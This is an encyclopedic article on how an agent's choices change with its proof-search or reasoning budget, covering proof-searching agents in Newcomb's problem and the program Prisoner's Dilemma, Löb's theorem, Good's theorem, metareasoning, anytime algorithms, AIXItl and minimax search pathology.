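# How an agent's decisions change with its proof-search or reasoning budget

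## What a reasoning budget is and how a choice can depend on it

A reasoning budget is the limit on how much an agent may compute before it acts. A chess program with two minutes on its clock has one, and so does a language model that may write only so much text before it answers. When the budget runs out, the agent has to act even if it hasn't settled the question. Decision theorists, game theorists and machine-learning researchers have all studied how the choice changes as the budget grows. A larger budget often leads to a better choice. It can also make the choice flip at a certain point, and sometimes the agent with more time to think gets a worse outcome, although most people expect extra reasoning to help or at worst change nothing.

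The simplest agent of this kind searches for a proof of some statement. If it finds one, it takes action *a*. If the search runs out, it takes its default action *d*. Write *k* for the length of the longest proof the agent can find (its proof-length bound) and *L* for the length of the shortest proof that exists. Then:

- if *k* < *L*, the agent does *d*;
- if *k* ≥ *L*, the agent does *a*.

The agent's goals and the facts of its situation are the same whether its budget is above or below *L*. If no proof exists, the agent does *d* at every budget.

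An agent that takes its default action has not judged whether the statement is true. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026), which states the theory of such agents in a language that lets a computer check every step, distinguishes having no proof of a statement within *k* characters from having a proof that the statement is false. The lack of a short proof does not give the agent a disproof. It can even be possible to prove that a given search will fail, but if that proof is longer than *k* characters, the agent cannot use it.

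The two-line rule above also leaves out that *L* can depend on *k*. This happens when the statement concerns the agent itself, or another agent that is reading its code. Raising *k* then produces a slightly different agent and a slightly different statement to prove, so *L* changes too. Most of the surprising results come from cases like this.

### Proofs and their length

A formal proof is a sequence of lines, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a program can check it. The usual system is Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can encode programs and proofs as numbers, which turns "this program returns 1" and "this statement has a proof" into statements of arithmetic.

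Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, explains that proof length has to be measured in characters rather than lines, because even a three-line proof can have a first line too long to fit on any physical computer. Critch also lets proofs write numbers in binary and define abbreviations, which makes them shorter. A bound of, say, 10,000 characters therefore means little unless the proof system is specified.

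The bound *k* on proof length determines which proofs an agent can find, but the time it takes to find them also depends on the search order. The agents in Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, check all strings in alphabetical order, which takes time exponential in the length of the proof. If the programmer put the right proof first, the same agent would finish in a fraction of a second and make the same choice.

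### Newcomb's problem, and an agent that acts on proofs

Two games recur in this literature. William Newcomb devised one, and *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick 1969) introduced it to philosophers. A being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices sets out two boxes, and the agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. The transparent box holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the being predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. In the version in Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem*, the predictor has filled the boxes and left before the agent chooses. The contents can no longer change, so taking both always adds $1,000, yet the agents who leave with $1,000,000 are the ones who take only the opaque box.

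Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, wrote Newcomb's problem as a short program. Its function world() runs the agent's code twice, once to decide what goes into the opaque box and once to pay out. The prediction is another run of the agent, so it is never wrong. world() returns 1,000,000 if the agent returns 1 (one box) and 1,000 if it returns 2 (both).

Slepnev's agent can read this program. It looks for proofs, up to a maximum length, of statements of the form "if I do *a*, I get *u*". When the search ends, it does the *a* with the largest *u* it has found. In Newcomb's problem, both of the statements it needs are easy to prove by replacing each call to the agent with 1 or 2 and working out the sum.

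Here the choice can change more than once as the limit rises. Suppose only those two proofs matter, and the proof about taking both boxes is shorter. If neither proof fits within the limit, the agent takes its default action. If only the shorter proof fits, the best payoff the agent knows of is $1,000, so it takes both boxes. If both proofs fit, it takes only the opaque box and gets $1,000,000.

In logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. The agent will take only one action, so any statement about what follows from the other action is true, whatever payoff it names. Slepnev explains why these statements don't mislead the agent. A proof that the agent will not do *a* could be extended by a few lines into a proof that *a* has any payoff one likes. The agent would find a proof of an absurdly large payoff, do *a*, and so make the first proof's conclusion false. A sound system therefore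 cannot supply a proof that the agent will not do *a* if the agent's proof-search budget leaves room for the extra lines. The statement the agent does act on has a true premise, because the agent makes it true by acting.

This guarantees the payoff of the action the agent takes. As a reader pointed out under the post, it does not show in the same sense what the agent would have got from the action it rejected. The design is a model for working out what follows from a decision rule. It was not meant for use, and Slepnev called it "completely impractical".

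### The Prisoner's Dilemma between programs

The other game is the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each cooperate or defect, once, with no reputation at stake. Critch uses these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the other player does, defecting raises a player's own payoff by 1 and lowers the other's by 2. Ordinary game theory therefore predicts that both will defect and get 1 each, though each would get 2 if both cooperated.

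In a source-reading game, the players are programs that can read each other's code before acting. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that this is enough for cooperation. A program can cooperate with exact copies of itself and defect against everything else, and a player facing it then gains nothing by submitting a different program. But Critch observes that adding one irrelevant comment to one copy's code will make the other copy defect.

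Critch's alternative, FairBot, responds to what the opponent will do, regardless of how its code is written. It searches for a proof of length *k* that the opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. Critch, Dennis and Russell call the same program DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", and also describe its mirror image, CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent will defect.

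CUPOD's reasoning budget can change its move against a program that always defects. Critch and colleagues work out that with a limit of 10 characters, CUPOD cannot write down even the simple proof that this opponent defects, so it cooperates and gets 0. This makes it exploitable, meaning that it cooperates with an opponent who defects. With a limit of a billion characters, about 200,000 pages, it easily finds the proof, defects and gets 1.

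Critch notes that when FairBot plays a program that always cooperates, it defects if *k* is too small for the proof. It then earns 3 under the payoffs above. With a larger *k*, it finds the proof, cooperates and earns 2.

So CUPOD gained a point from a longer search, while FairBot lost one, and neither program made a mistake. FairBot's designer accepts the lost point to give other designers a reason to write programs that cooperate, even though this does not maximise FairBot's payoff against its current opponent.

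### Löb's theorem

When two FairBots play each other, each searches for a proof about a program that is searching for a proof about it. Logicians settle such cases with a theorem that Martin Löb proved in the 1950s: if a formal system proves "if *p* is provable, then *p*", it proves *p*.

By Löb's theorem, Peano Arithmetic can prove "if Peano Arithmetic proves *p*, then *p* is true" only for statements *p* that it already proves. This may be surprising, because everything Peano Arithmetic proves about the whole numbers is true, and one might expect it to prove this implication for every *p*.

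The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* traces Löb's theorem to a question that Leon Henkin posed in 1952. Kurt Gödel had built a sentence that amounts to "I am not provable" and had shown that it is true but has no proof. Henkin asked whether a sentence *H* that amounts to "I am provable" is provable. Either answer seems consistent, since *H* would be true if it had a proof and false if it had none. Because *H* means that *H* is provable, the system proves "if *H* is provable, then *H*". By Löb's theorem, it therefore proves *H*, so *H* is true.

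A program that acts as soon as it finds a proof that it will act is much like *H*. If it finds such a proof, it acts, which makes the proved statement true. Löb's theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs, so agents with a budget need the bounded version that Critch proved, which applies only when the budget is large enough.

### Reasoning tokens and effort settings

Language models have looser budgets. A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers, and developers measure that writing in reasoning tokens, which are pieces of text about the size of a short word. According to OpenAI's developer guide, a model may produce from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them, depending on the problem's difficulty.

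Users mostly control this through an effort setting, such as low, medium or high. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* states that developers do not set a token budget for thinking. They can set a hard cap on the total output, including both reasoning and answer, and an effort level, which guides how much the model thinks but does not guarantee a token count. Anthropic's companion page, *Effort*, describes the setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget".

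Some older models take an explicit token budget instead of an effort level, which matters when reading experiments on them. According to *Reasoning*, a page of documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI) model-testing software, Anthropic and Google have both deprecated these budgets in favour of effort levels. For the older Claude and Gemini models that take no effort level, the software converts the effort label into a token budget, from 2,048 tokens at "minimal" to 32,000 at the top. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6, the label acts only as a ceiling, and the model may do no reasoning on an easy prompt even at high effort.

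Results about proof-length bounds do not automatically apply to token budgets, or vice versa. A proof search with a larger *k* covers every string that the smaller search covered, and more, but a model at higher effort writes a different text that may share nothing with the shorter one. A proof in a sound system is correct, whereas a chain of reasoning in English can go wrong at any step, and a longer chain has more steps. Effort settings also change more than when the model stops. Anthropic's system writes the effort level into the prompt, so two runs at different levels start from different inputs.

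There is usually no default action either. OpenAI warns that if a model reaches its output cap while still reasoning, the user may pay for the tokens and receive no visible answer. Someone who builds an agent on such a model can add a fallback, but that fallback is their choice and has to be included in the description of the agent. The theorems about *k* can suggest what to look for in language models, but experiments have to determine whether it is there.

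### Four views of what more reasoning does

The most familiar view is that more reasoning helps. An anytime algorithm, which can stop at any moment and return its best answer so far, seems to lose nothing but time by running longer. AI companies offer effort settings based on this view. OpenAI tells developers that a model at higher effort thinks more completely and gives better responses. Anthropic is more guarded, saying that Claude Fable 5.2 achieves most of the gain by the "high" setting and that gains above it are uneven and depend on the task. The view is strongest when an agent works alone on a problem that does not change in response to its reasoning.

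In games where agents read each other's source code, the reasoning budget seems to decide which self-fulfilling outcome they reach. Critch and colleagues prove that when the budget *k* is large, two copies of DUPOC, which looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates, both cooperate, while two copies of CUPOD, which looks for a proof that its opponent defects, both defect. On this view, whether extra reasoning helps or harms depends on what the designer told the program to look for. The budget can also decide the outcome for a single agent. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that chooses between $5 and $10. It takes the $10 by default, but takes the $5 if its proof search is long enough.

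Others argue that more reasoning can leave an agent worse off when others predict its choices. One example is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is weaker than the agent. An agent with enough computing power can work out what the predictor must have concluded, treat the contents of the opaque box as settled, and take both boxes for the extra $1,000. If the predictor can foresee this, it leaves the opaque box empty. The agent then gets less than it would have without the extra power, even though every step of its calculation is correct.

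If later reasoning can do harm, an agent might decide early how much that reasoning will count. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned certain facts, which here would be mathematical facts it has yet to compute. To choose that policy, it needs beliefs about statements it has neither proved nor refuted. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes one source of such beliefs, the logical inductor, which gives each arithmetical statement a new price each day, like a share price, as proofs come in. The prices must be good enough that no trader with limited computing time and limited risk can make unlimited profit from them. Demski and Garrabrant list combining updatelessness with this kind of uncertainty among the open problems of decision theory. Part of the difficulty is that early beliefs are ill-informed. An agent that commits itself on the first day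 avoids any harm from its later reasoning but also loses the benefit of anything useful it would have worked out.

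## Why more deliberation should help a lone agent, and when it does not

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that free evidence never lowers an agent's expected utility, the probability-weighted average payoff of its choice. The proof is also the best argument for a larger reasoning budget, because a calculation can play the same role as evidence. An agent that works alone and has time to spare should expect more thinking to help, or at worst to make no difference.

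### Good's theorem

Skyrms (1990), in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out the proof. An agent can pick an act *a* now, or run a free experiment first and then pick. If it picks now, it has to settle on one act for every result *e* that the experiment might have had. If it waits, it can pick the best act for each result separately. With P(e) for the probability of a result and U(a, e) for the expected utility of an act given that result, the comparison is:

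> maxₐ Σₑ P(e) · U(a, e) ≤ Σₑ P(e) · maxₐ U(a, e)

The left side is the value of choosing now, and the right side is the value of choosing after seeing the experiment's result. The right side cannot be smaller, because an agent that has seen the result can ignore it and do what it would have done without it. The two sides are equal only if the same act is best whatever the experiment shows. Skyrms reports that Frank Ramsey sketched a version of this argument in two unpublished manuscript pages in the 1920s.

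The result of a calculation, unlike that of an experiment, already follows from what the agent knows. Textbook probability theory assumes that an agent sees all such consequences at once, so it can't represent learning by thinking. Good called probabilities that change through thought alone "dynamic probabilities", and Skyrms shows that the theorem also covers them if the agent trusts the opinions that its thinking will lead to. For example, if the agent learned that it would end up giving a statement a probability of 70 per cent, it should give the statement 70 per cent now. Its present estimate therefore equals the average of the estimates it might end up with. Skyrms needs no other assumption about the thinking, which could be a proof search, a simulation or a flash of insight.

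### The net value of one more computation

Real deliberation takes time and computation. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces the idea of taking this into account to 1968, when Good and J. E. Matheson independently proposed choosing computations by how much they were expected to improve the decision. Good wanted to use this to control the search in a chess program. In the late 1980s Eric Horvitz developed the idea for medical software, and Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied it to a program that plays Othello.

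Write μᵢ for the agent's current estimate of what action *i* is worth, μᵢ′ for the estimate it will have after the computation, and *c* for the computation's cost. If the agent is going to act straight afterwards, the net value of the computation is:

> E[maxᵢ μᵢ′] − maxᵢ μᵢ − c

Suppose an agent estimates the values of two options at 10 and 9. It can run a computation that will revise the second estimate to either 6 or 12, with equal chance, but doing so reduces the value it ends up with by 0.2. The agent will keep the first option, worth 10, if the new estimate is 6, and switch to the second if it is 12. The average is 11, compared with 10 if the agent chooses without thinking further, so thinking is worth 11 − 10 − 0.2 = 0.8.

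This agent reverses its choice half the time, and all of the gain from the extra computation comes from those reversals. If the computation could only move the second estimate to 8.5 or 9.5, the agent would keep the first option either way and would have wasted 0.2, because more thought helps only if it might change the choice. A reversal after more thought is therefore not in itself a fault, though it may make the agent look unstable to someone comparing its behaviour at the two budgets.

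The formula accounts for only the next step, so it can make an agent stop too soon. A single step that raises the second estimate from 9 to 9.5 doesn't change the choice, but several in a row might raise it past 10, and the whole series is worth running if it uses few enough resources. Hay and colleagues prove that this one-step rule never makes an agent continue computing when the best possible rule would have it stop.

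They also limit how long a sensible agent thinks. The expected number of computations is at most the value of knowing everything relevant, divided by the utility lost to each computation. In the example above, if the computation reveals the second option's true worth, full knowledge is worth 1. Since each step loses 0.2, a well-designed agent would average at most five steps.

The limit applies to the average, and a particular run can go on much longer. Hay and colleagues describe an agent choosing between an option that succeeds half the time and another whose success rate is either one third or two thirds. The agent can simulate the second option, and each simulation takes little computation. A simulated success followed by a simulated failure leaves it as uncertain as before, so if another simulation was worth running then, it still is. This can repeat any number of times. The agent will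 eventually stop, with probability 1, but by then it may have used more computation than the decision was worth, without making a mistake at any step.

Designers still use this calculation. *DeepJEPA* (2026) describes a planning system that uses a learned world model to predict where each candidate plan would lead. The system can refine each prediction up to four times, and it stops when the gain it expects from another round falls below a threshold. Because it cannot observe how much an extra round would have improved the final plan, its designers train it on how much each round reduces the prediction error instead.

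### Anytime algorithms and stopping rules

Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced the term "anytime algorithm" in 1988, in work on planning under time pressure. They decided how long such an algorithm should run by using a performance profile, which gives the expected quality of the answer for each running time. A designer can measure this profile by running the algorithm on many practice problems. In the 1990s Shlomo Zilberstein worked out how to divide time among several anytime algorithms that feed into one another. He also listed desirable properties for each algorithm. The quality of the answer should be measurable, should never fall with more running time, and should rise quickly at first and more slowly later.

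Suppose delay costs 0.8 a second and the profile is as follows:

| Seconds | Expected value of the answer | Value after the cost of delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 8 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 9 | 6.6 |
| 4 | 9.5 | 6.3 |

The agent should stop after three seconds, because the fourth would gain 0.5 and lose 0.8. Stopping when the next second would lose more than it gains works here because the gains keep shrinking. This rule would fail for the simple proof-searching agent, whose profile is flat until the budget reaches the length *L* of the shortest proof and then jumps. An agent following the rule would stop during the flat stretch. To do better, it would need some idea of where the jump might be.

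*Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 1987) describes a computer in an intensive-care unit that estimates the probability that a patient has a certain condition, in order to decide on a costly treatment. The estimate becomes more precise the longer the program runs, but the patient is struggling to breathe in the meantime. Horvitz multiplies the value of the answer by a factor that falls from one towards zero as time passes. The product rises to a peak, which is the best moment to act, and then declines even though precision is still improving.

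If the patient suddenly gets worse, the factor falls faster, which may change the best method as well as the best stopping time. Horvitz compares a random sampling method, which is better in the long run, with a rougher method that leaves out the less important parts of the problem and improves faster at the start. The sampling method is better for the stable patient, and the rougher one is better for the deteriorating patient. When time is very short, a stored rule that needs almost no computation can be better than either.

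An anytime algorithm can keep its best answer so far only if it can determine which of two answers is better. A program looking for a short delivery route can compare routes by adding up the distances, but a program choosing a chess move can only estimate which move is better.

### AIXItl and its proof-length bound

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXItl in 2000 to try to get a guarantee for an agent in almost any environment. It is a bounded version of AIXI, an ideal agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No program can compute AIXI's choices. AIXItl limits program length (*l*), computing time per action (*t*) and proof length (*k*, as before).

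AIXItl chooses among programs that each output an action together with a rating, which is a number for the reward the program expects to earn from then on. It works as follows:

1. Before acting at all, it checks every string up to the proof-length bound. It keeps a program if one of these strings proves that the program never overrates itself, meaning that its rating never exceeds its true expected reward as AIXI would calculate it.
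2. It discards programs longer than *l*.
3. At each step, it runs every remaining program for at most time *t* and takes the action of the one with the highest rating. A program that has not finished gets a rating of zero.

The proof requirement prevents a program from winning every time by giving itself an enormous rating. Hutter proves that AIXItl's rating at each step is at least as high as that of any program within the length and time limits for which a short enough proof exists. Raising a limit adds candidates and removes none, so the top rating in a given situation never falls. The action may change, however, if a newly admitted program has a higher rating than the others. As all three limits grow without bound, the best provable ratings approach AIXI's value, but no one can compute in advance how large the limits must be to get within a given distance of it.

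This guarantee is limited. The agent excludes even an excellent program if the proof that the program never overrates itself is too long. It can also admit a program that rates itself far below what it would earn, then choose a mediocre program with a more accurate rating instead. The agent needs an enormous amount of computation: the initial search takes time that grows exponentially with *k*, and each action takes up to about 2ˡ times *t*. Hutter's result shows that an agent can turn more computation into better provable ratings, but nobody could run his agent at a useful size.

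### A game in which a rational player declines to compute

Most game theory ignores the time and effort that computation takes. *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) shows how strange this is with a one-player game. The player sees a random odd number and can either say whether it is prime or play safe. A correct answer earns $2, a wrong one loses $1,000, and playing safe earns $1. In standard theory, the player should always work out the answer, even if the number has a million digits. But most people would play safe once the number got long enough, because the extra dollar wouldn't be worth the computing.

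Halpern and Pass have the player choose a program instead of an action. The payoff depends on what the program outputs and on a measure of its complexity, such as its running time. In one version of the game, the numbers are about 100 binary digits long. A program that prints a fixed answer is free, while any program that tests the number runs past a time limit and pays 2:

| Program | Average payoff |
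|---|---|
| Test the number, then answer | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| Always answer "not prime" | about −27 |
| Always play safe | 1 |

The middle figure follows because roughly 3 per cent of odd numbers of that size are prime. A player who always answers "not prime" is right about 97 per cent of the time, but the $1,000 penalty outweighs those wins. The best program plays safe without reading the number.

For any particular number, a program that prints the right answer without computing anything would earn 2, which is better than playing safe. But the player can't pick that program without knowing whether the number is prime. Halpern and Pass therefore judge a program by its average payoff over all the numbers it might be given, and by that standard playing safe is best.

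The right choice also depends on which algorithms exist. If the time limit is long enough to run a fast randomised test that is almost always right, the player should compute after all. Halpern and Pass use the same model for games between several players, including repeated games in which using memory lowers a player's utility.

Their model counts the computation a player uses to run a program but not the computation needed to find the best program. A real agent has to use some of its budget to decide whether to think, and could use more to decide whether that decision is worth thinking about. Horvitz saw the same problem and concluded that designers would have to limit this reasoning by experience or rule of thumb, since otherwise the regress has no end.

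### When deeper search chooses worse

In the cases above, more thinking can lower the agent's average payoff only by using up time or other resources. Around 1980 Donald Beal and Dana Nau independently found cases in which searching deeper led to worse decisions, even ignoring the resources it used. They were studying minimax, the standard method for programs that play games such as chess. The program looks a fixed number of moves ahead and uses an evaluation function to estimate how good the resulting positions are. It then works backwards, assuming that it will choose the best moves for itself and that its opponent will choose the moves that are worst for it. Nearly everyone had assumed that looking further ahead would improve play.

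In Beal's model, each position is either won or lost for the player whose turn it is, and the evaluation function makes independent mistakes. Luštrek's *Minimax Pathology and Real-Number Minimax Model* (2004) gives the equations. For example, a game might have two moves in each position and 38.2 per cent of positions lost at every level, with an evaluation function that mislabels 10 per cent of the positions where the search stops.

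If a position one move earlier is lost, both moves from it lead to positions that are won for the opponent. Mislabelling either one makes the lost position look won, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent. If the position is won, the error rate is lower, about 7.1 per cent, because every winning move has to look bad. Weighted by how common won and lost positions are, one level of search raises the overall error from 10 per cent to 11.7 per cent. Two levels raise it to 14.1 per cent and three to 16.0 per cent. Luštrek notes that when both sides start with an equal chance of winning, the error approaches 50 per cent as the search deepens, which makes minimax useless.

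Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, found the effect in a playable game that Judea Pearl had invented for another purpose. The board is a grid of random ones and zeros. The players take turns cutting it in half, one vertically and the other horizontally, and throwing one half away. The last square decides who wins. Nau used the number of ones left on the board as the evaluation function, which is a reasonable guide and becomes much more accurate towards the end of the game.

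Nau looked at positions where one move wins and the other loses, so that a coin toss would be right half the time. With 15 moves left to play, minimax chose correctly this often:

| Search depth | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| 1 | 58.8% |
| 5 | 56.3% |
| 9 | 54.6% |
| 13 | 50.1% |
| 14 | 100% |

A program that looks 13 moves ahead chooses no better than chance. At 14 moves, the search gets close enough to the end of the game for the evaluation to be exact, so every choice is correct. A designer who tested budgets only up to depth 13 would conclude that searching deeper harms this agent, which is false at depth 14.

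### Why chess programs escape

Chess programs had for years been getting stronger by searching deeper, so Pearl's game had to be unusual in some way. Nau argued that the difference was that neighbouring positions in Pearl's game are unrelated in strength. In chess, a strong position usually leads to other strong positions, whereas the two halves of a random board in Pearl's game are independent. To test this, Nau kept the rules and the evaluation function but set up the board so that related positions had similar strength. In this version, with 14 moves left, the share of correct choices rose from 87.7 per cent at depth 1 to 98.1 per cent at depth 12.

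Nau (1983), in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, reports another explanation, from Pearl. In games like Pearl's, deeper search helps only if the evaluation error falls by more than half with each extra level, which is a hard condition to meet. But real games contain traps and sudden endings, where the program can determine the winner with certainty. When Pearl scattered such endings through the game, the harm from deeper search disappeared. Abramson's *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* supports this with an experiment from the mid-1980s, which ran one program with two evaluation functions. Deeper search made play worse with the function that recognised wins only at the very end of the game, but not with the one that recognised wins at various earlier points.

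Luštrek's 2004 paper further supports Nau's side. It replaces "won" and "lost" with real numbers and places each position's value near that of the position before it. In this model, minimax reduces errors. The larger of two noisy estimates for nearby positions varies less than either estimate alone, so some of the noise cancels at each level. Luštrek also examined 450,000 positions searched by the chess program Crafty and found that the values of successive positions cluster roughly as the model assumes.

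Whether deeper search helps also depends on how many moves each position offers and how many different values the evaluation function can give. In Nau's 1983 simulations of Pearl's game with six moves left, searching four moves ahead instead of one raised the share of correct choices from 80.9 to 83.3 per cent when each position offered two moves, but lowered it from 63.7 to 57.7 per cent when each offered five. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (Luštrek, 2008) found that deeper search becomes harmful again if the evaluation function can give only a few different values. Each level of minimax removes high and low values, and after a few levels only two may be left, as in Beal's model.

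In *When is it better not to look ahead?* (2010), Nau, Luštrek and colleagues brought these explanations together. According to *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022), which summarises their results, deeper search does most harm when each position offers many moves, nearby positions differ widely in value, and the evaluation function is coarse. They found that the problem is not widespread in real games, though it occurs in parts of chess and some versions of the board game kalah.

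Nau's 1983 paper also tried to fix the problem by treating each estimate as a probability of winning and combining the probabilities, whereas minimax treats each estimate as if it were exact. With this method, the program no longer made fewer correct choices in Pearl's game as it searched deeper. This suggests that the extra search was producing useful information and that minimax was misusing it. In a tournament of 3,200 games, however, the new method won only slightly more often than minimax.

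Deeper lookahead can lead to worse moves even without an opponent. *Thinking Too Much* describes this effect in programs that find a path across a map by looking a limited distance ahead, moving, and looking again. The paper treats it as a practical problem, whereas in games the effect had appeared mainly in theory.

### Planning too far ahead with a poor model

A lone planner may also have an inaccurate model of the world. Nan Jiang, Alex Kulesza, Satinder Singh and Richard Lewis studied this in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015). Their agent estimates from limited experience how its actions change its surroundings, then finds the best plan under those estimates. How far ahead it plans depends on a discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less. The effective horizon is about 1/(1 − γ) steps, so γ = 0.9 gives about 10 steps and γ = 0.99 gives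 about 100.

Jiang and colleagues judge the agent by the long horizon but let it plan with a shorter one. They prove an upper limit on how much it can lose, with two terms. The first is the loss from ignoring distant rewards, which shrinks as the planning horizon grows. The second comes from errors in the model. It shrinks with more data but grows at least as fast as the square of the horizon, because a small error in each predicted step compounds over a long plan. Cutting the horizon from 100 steps to 10 divides that square by 100. With little data, the best horizon is therefore often short, and it lengthens as the agent gets more data. Their simulations on randomly generated problems showed the same pattern.

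They compare the effect to overfitting in statistics, where a flexible model fits the noise in a small sample. If only the next reward matters, and the agent knows what it is, errors about later events cannot change the plan. As the agent looks further ahead, more plans could be best under one model or another, and chance features of the data can more easily lead it to choose a bad one. An agent in this position would do better to use a larger budget to collect data than to plan further ahead.

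### What the case for deliberation assumes

All these exceptions violate the condition Skyrms attached to Good's theorem, that the agent's later estimates should be right on average. In the earlier example with options estimated at 10 and 9, if the second really is worth 9 and the results of 6 and 12 are only noise, the agent still expects an average of 11 from thinking, before the deduction of 0.2 for doing so. But half the time it keeps the first option and gets 10, and half the time it switches and gets 9. It averages 9.5, or 9.3 after the deduction, when it could have had 10 by acting at once.

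The agent can't detect this from its own estimates, which look the same in both cases. It needs a record of how accurate its earlier estimates were, which is why designers measure performance profiles on problems whose answers they can check. Inverse scaling in language models, where longer reasoning lowers performance, may partly be the same kind of problem.

The other assumption is that the agent's situation does not depend on whether it deliberates. Skyrms illustrates how this can fail with an old film joke in which Costello has to keep a match dry, then says he is sure it works because he lit it earlier. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* (Schwarz 2021) gives a case with a predictor. An agent will choose between a black box and a white box, and may first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. If a reliable predictor expected the agent to look, the black box holds $1 and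 the white box nothing. Otherwise the white box holds $2 and the black box nothing.

The agent thinks the two predictions are equally likely. If it doesn't look, it takes the white box and expects $1. If it looks, it becomes confident that the predictor expected this, so it takes the black box. Before looking, the agent values that plan at only 50 cents, because there is an even chance that the black box is empty. It therefore does better not to look, even though looking costs nothing and the weather doesn't affect the payoff. This calculation assumes that the agent's actions don't change what is in the boxes, as causal decision theory requires.

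Philosophers disagree about how far the theorem can be repaired. Skyrms argues that it holds if the agent describes the possible states of the world by what its acts would cause. Schwarz is unconvinced, and thinks that even a careful version must also assume that the agent's decision to find something out doesn't affect what it will find. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that the guarantee fails in games when a player's actions change how likely the states are. A proof-searching program whose opponent reads its code may face a similar problem.

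## How a longer proof search flips cooperation and defection

In a source-reading game, an agent's budget is visible to its opponent, because the proof-length bound *k* is a number in the code that the opponent reads. Changing *k* can therefore change what both players do. Critch and colleagues show this with CUPOD(*k*), which cooperates unless it proves that its opponent will defect, and DUPOC(*k*), or FairBot, which defects unless it proves that its opponent will cooperate. With the same payoffs as before, the outcomes are:

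| Players | Very small *k* | Large *k* |
|---|---|---|
| CUPOD and a program that always defects | CUPOD cooperates and gets 0 | Both defect, 1 each |
| CUPOD and CUPOD | Both cooperate, 2 each | Both defect, 1 each |
| DUPOC and a program that always cooperates | DUPOC defects and gets 3 | Both cooperate, 2 each |
| DUPOC and DUPOC | Both defect, 1 each | Both cooperate, 2 each |

Against an opponent with a fixed action, a longer search finds a proof that already existed. But the larger budget lowers each player's score by one point when two copies of CUPOD play each other, and raises it by one point when two copies of DUPOC do.

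If two copies of DUPOC defect at some budget, no proof that they cooperate exists at any length, because a sound system proves only true statements. When they cooperate at a larger budget, they are slightly different programs from the original pair, and a proof that they cooperate exists and fits within the new budget. The longer search therefore finds a proof about the new programs, rather than one about the old programs that was previously just out of range.

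### Why most people predict the wrong outcome

Across several talks, Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two copies of DUPOC would do against each other with a large proof-search budget. The audiences had around five minutes to discuss it in small groups. About 95 per cent predicted that the search would use up its budget and the programs would defect.

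Most of them reasoned that one copy can cooperate only if it proves that the other will, which means proving that the other proves that the first will, and so on. Such a proof would have infinitely many layers, so it couldn't fit within any limit. Others noticed that cooperation and defection both seem self-consistent, and concluded that no proof could favour either.

A proof about a search can describe the search in general terms and doesn't have to contain whatever the search would find, contrary to the assumption behind the infinite-regress argument. DUPOC(*k*) checks every string of up to *k* characters, so if any of them proves that its opponent cooperates, DUPOC(*k*) cooperates. Stating this takes a few lines however large *k* is, and it covers all the layers of the regress at once. A bounded form of Löb's theorem then gets from "if there is a short proof that they cooperate, they cooperate"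 to "they cooperate".

DUPOC cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, but it doesn't check for a proof of defection. The argument from self-consistency doesn't account for this difference. CUPOD checks only for a proof of defection, so the theorem that makes two copies of DUPOC cooperate makes two copies of CUPOD defect.

CUPOD cooperates less easily than DUPOC, though many readers expect the reverse because CUPOD gives its opponent the benefit of the doubt and never exploits anyone. Critch and colleagues warn that if two institutions cooperate only because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection, becoming transparent to each other could end the cooperation. They suggest that such institutions adopt DUPOC-like policies first.

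### From unlimited searches to limited ones

Slepnev posed the puzzle in 2010 in *AI cooperation in practice*. A program checks all proofs up to some enormous size and returns 1 if it finds a proof that it returns 1. In a harder version, two programs each look for a proof that they will return the same value, possibly using different length limits and proof systems.

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues removed the limit on proof length. Their FairBot cooperates if there is a proof, of any length, that its opponent cooperates. No computer could run this FairBot, because no program can decide in general whether a statement has a proof, but removing the limit makes the mathematics much simpler. FairBot is what they call a modal agent, meaning that its actions depend only on whether certain statements are provable about what the opponent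 does against the agent itself and against simpler agents. Barasz and colleagues found a way to compute the outcome between any two modal agents, and two of the researchers wrote a program that does it.

They were confident that limiting the proof search would make no difference. They noted that logicians already knew bounded versions of Löb's theorem, and that a FairBot with a large enough limit would cooperate with itself, as the unlimited one does.

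Critch was less sure. His blog post *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 3* compares the question to Hilbert's hotel, a thought experiment showing that an infinite set, unlike a finite one, can be matched one to one with only part of itself. Perhaps only an agent with infinite resources could reason about itself in the way Löb's theorem requires.

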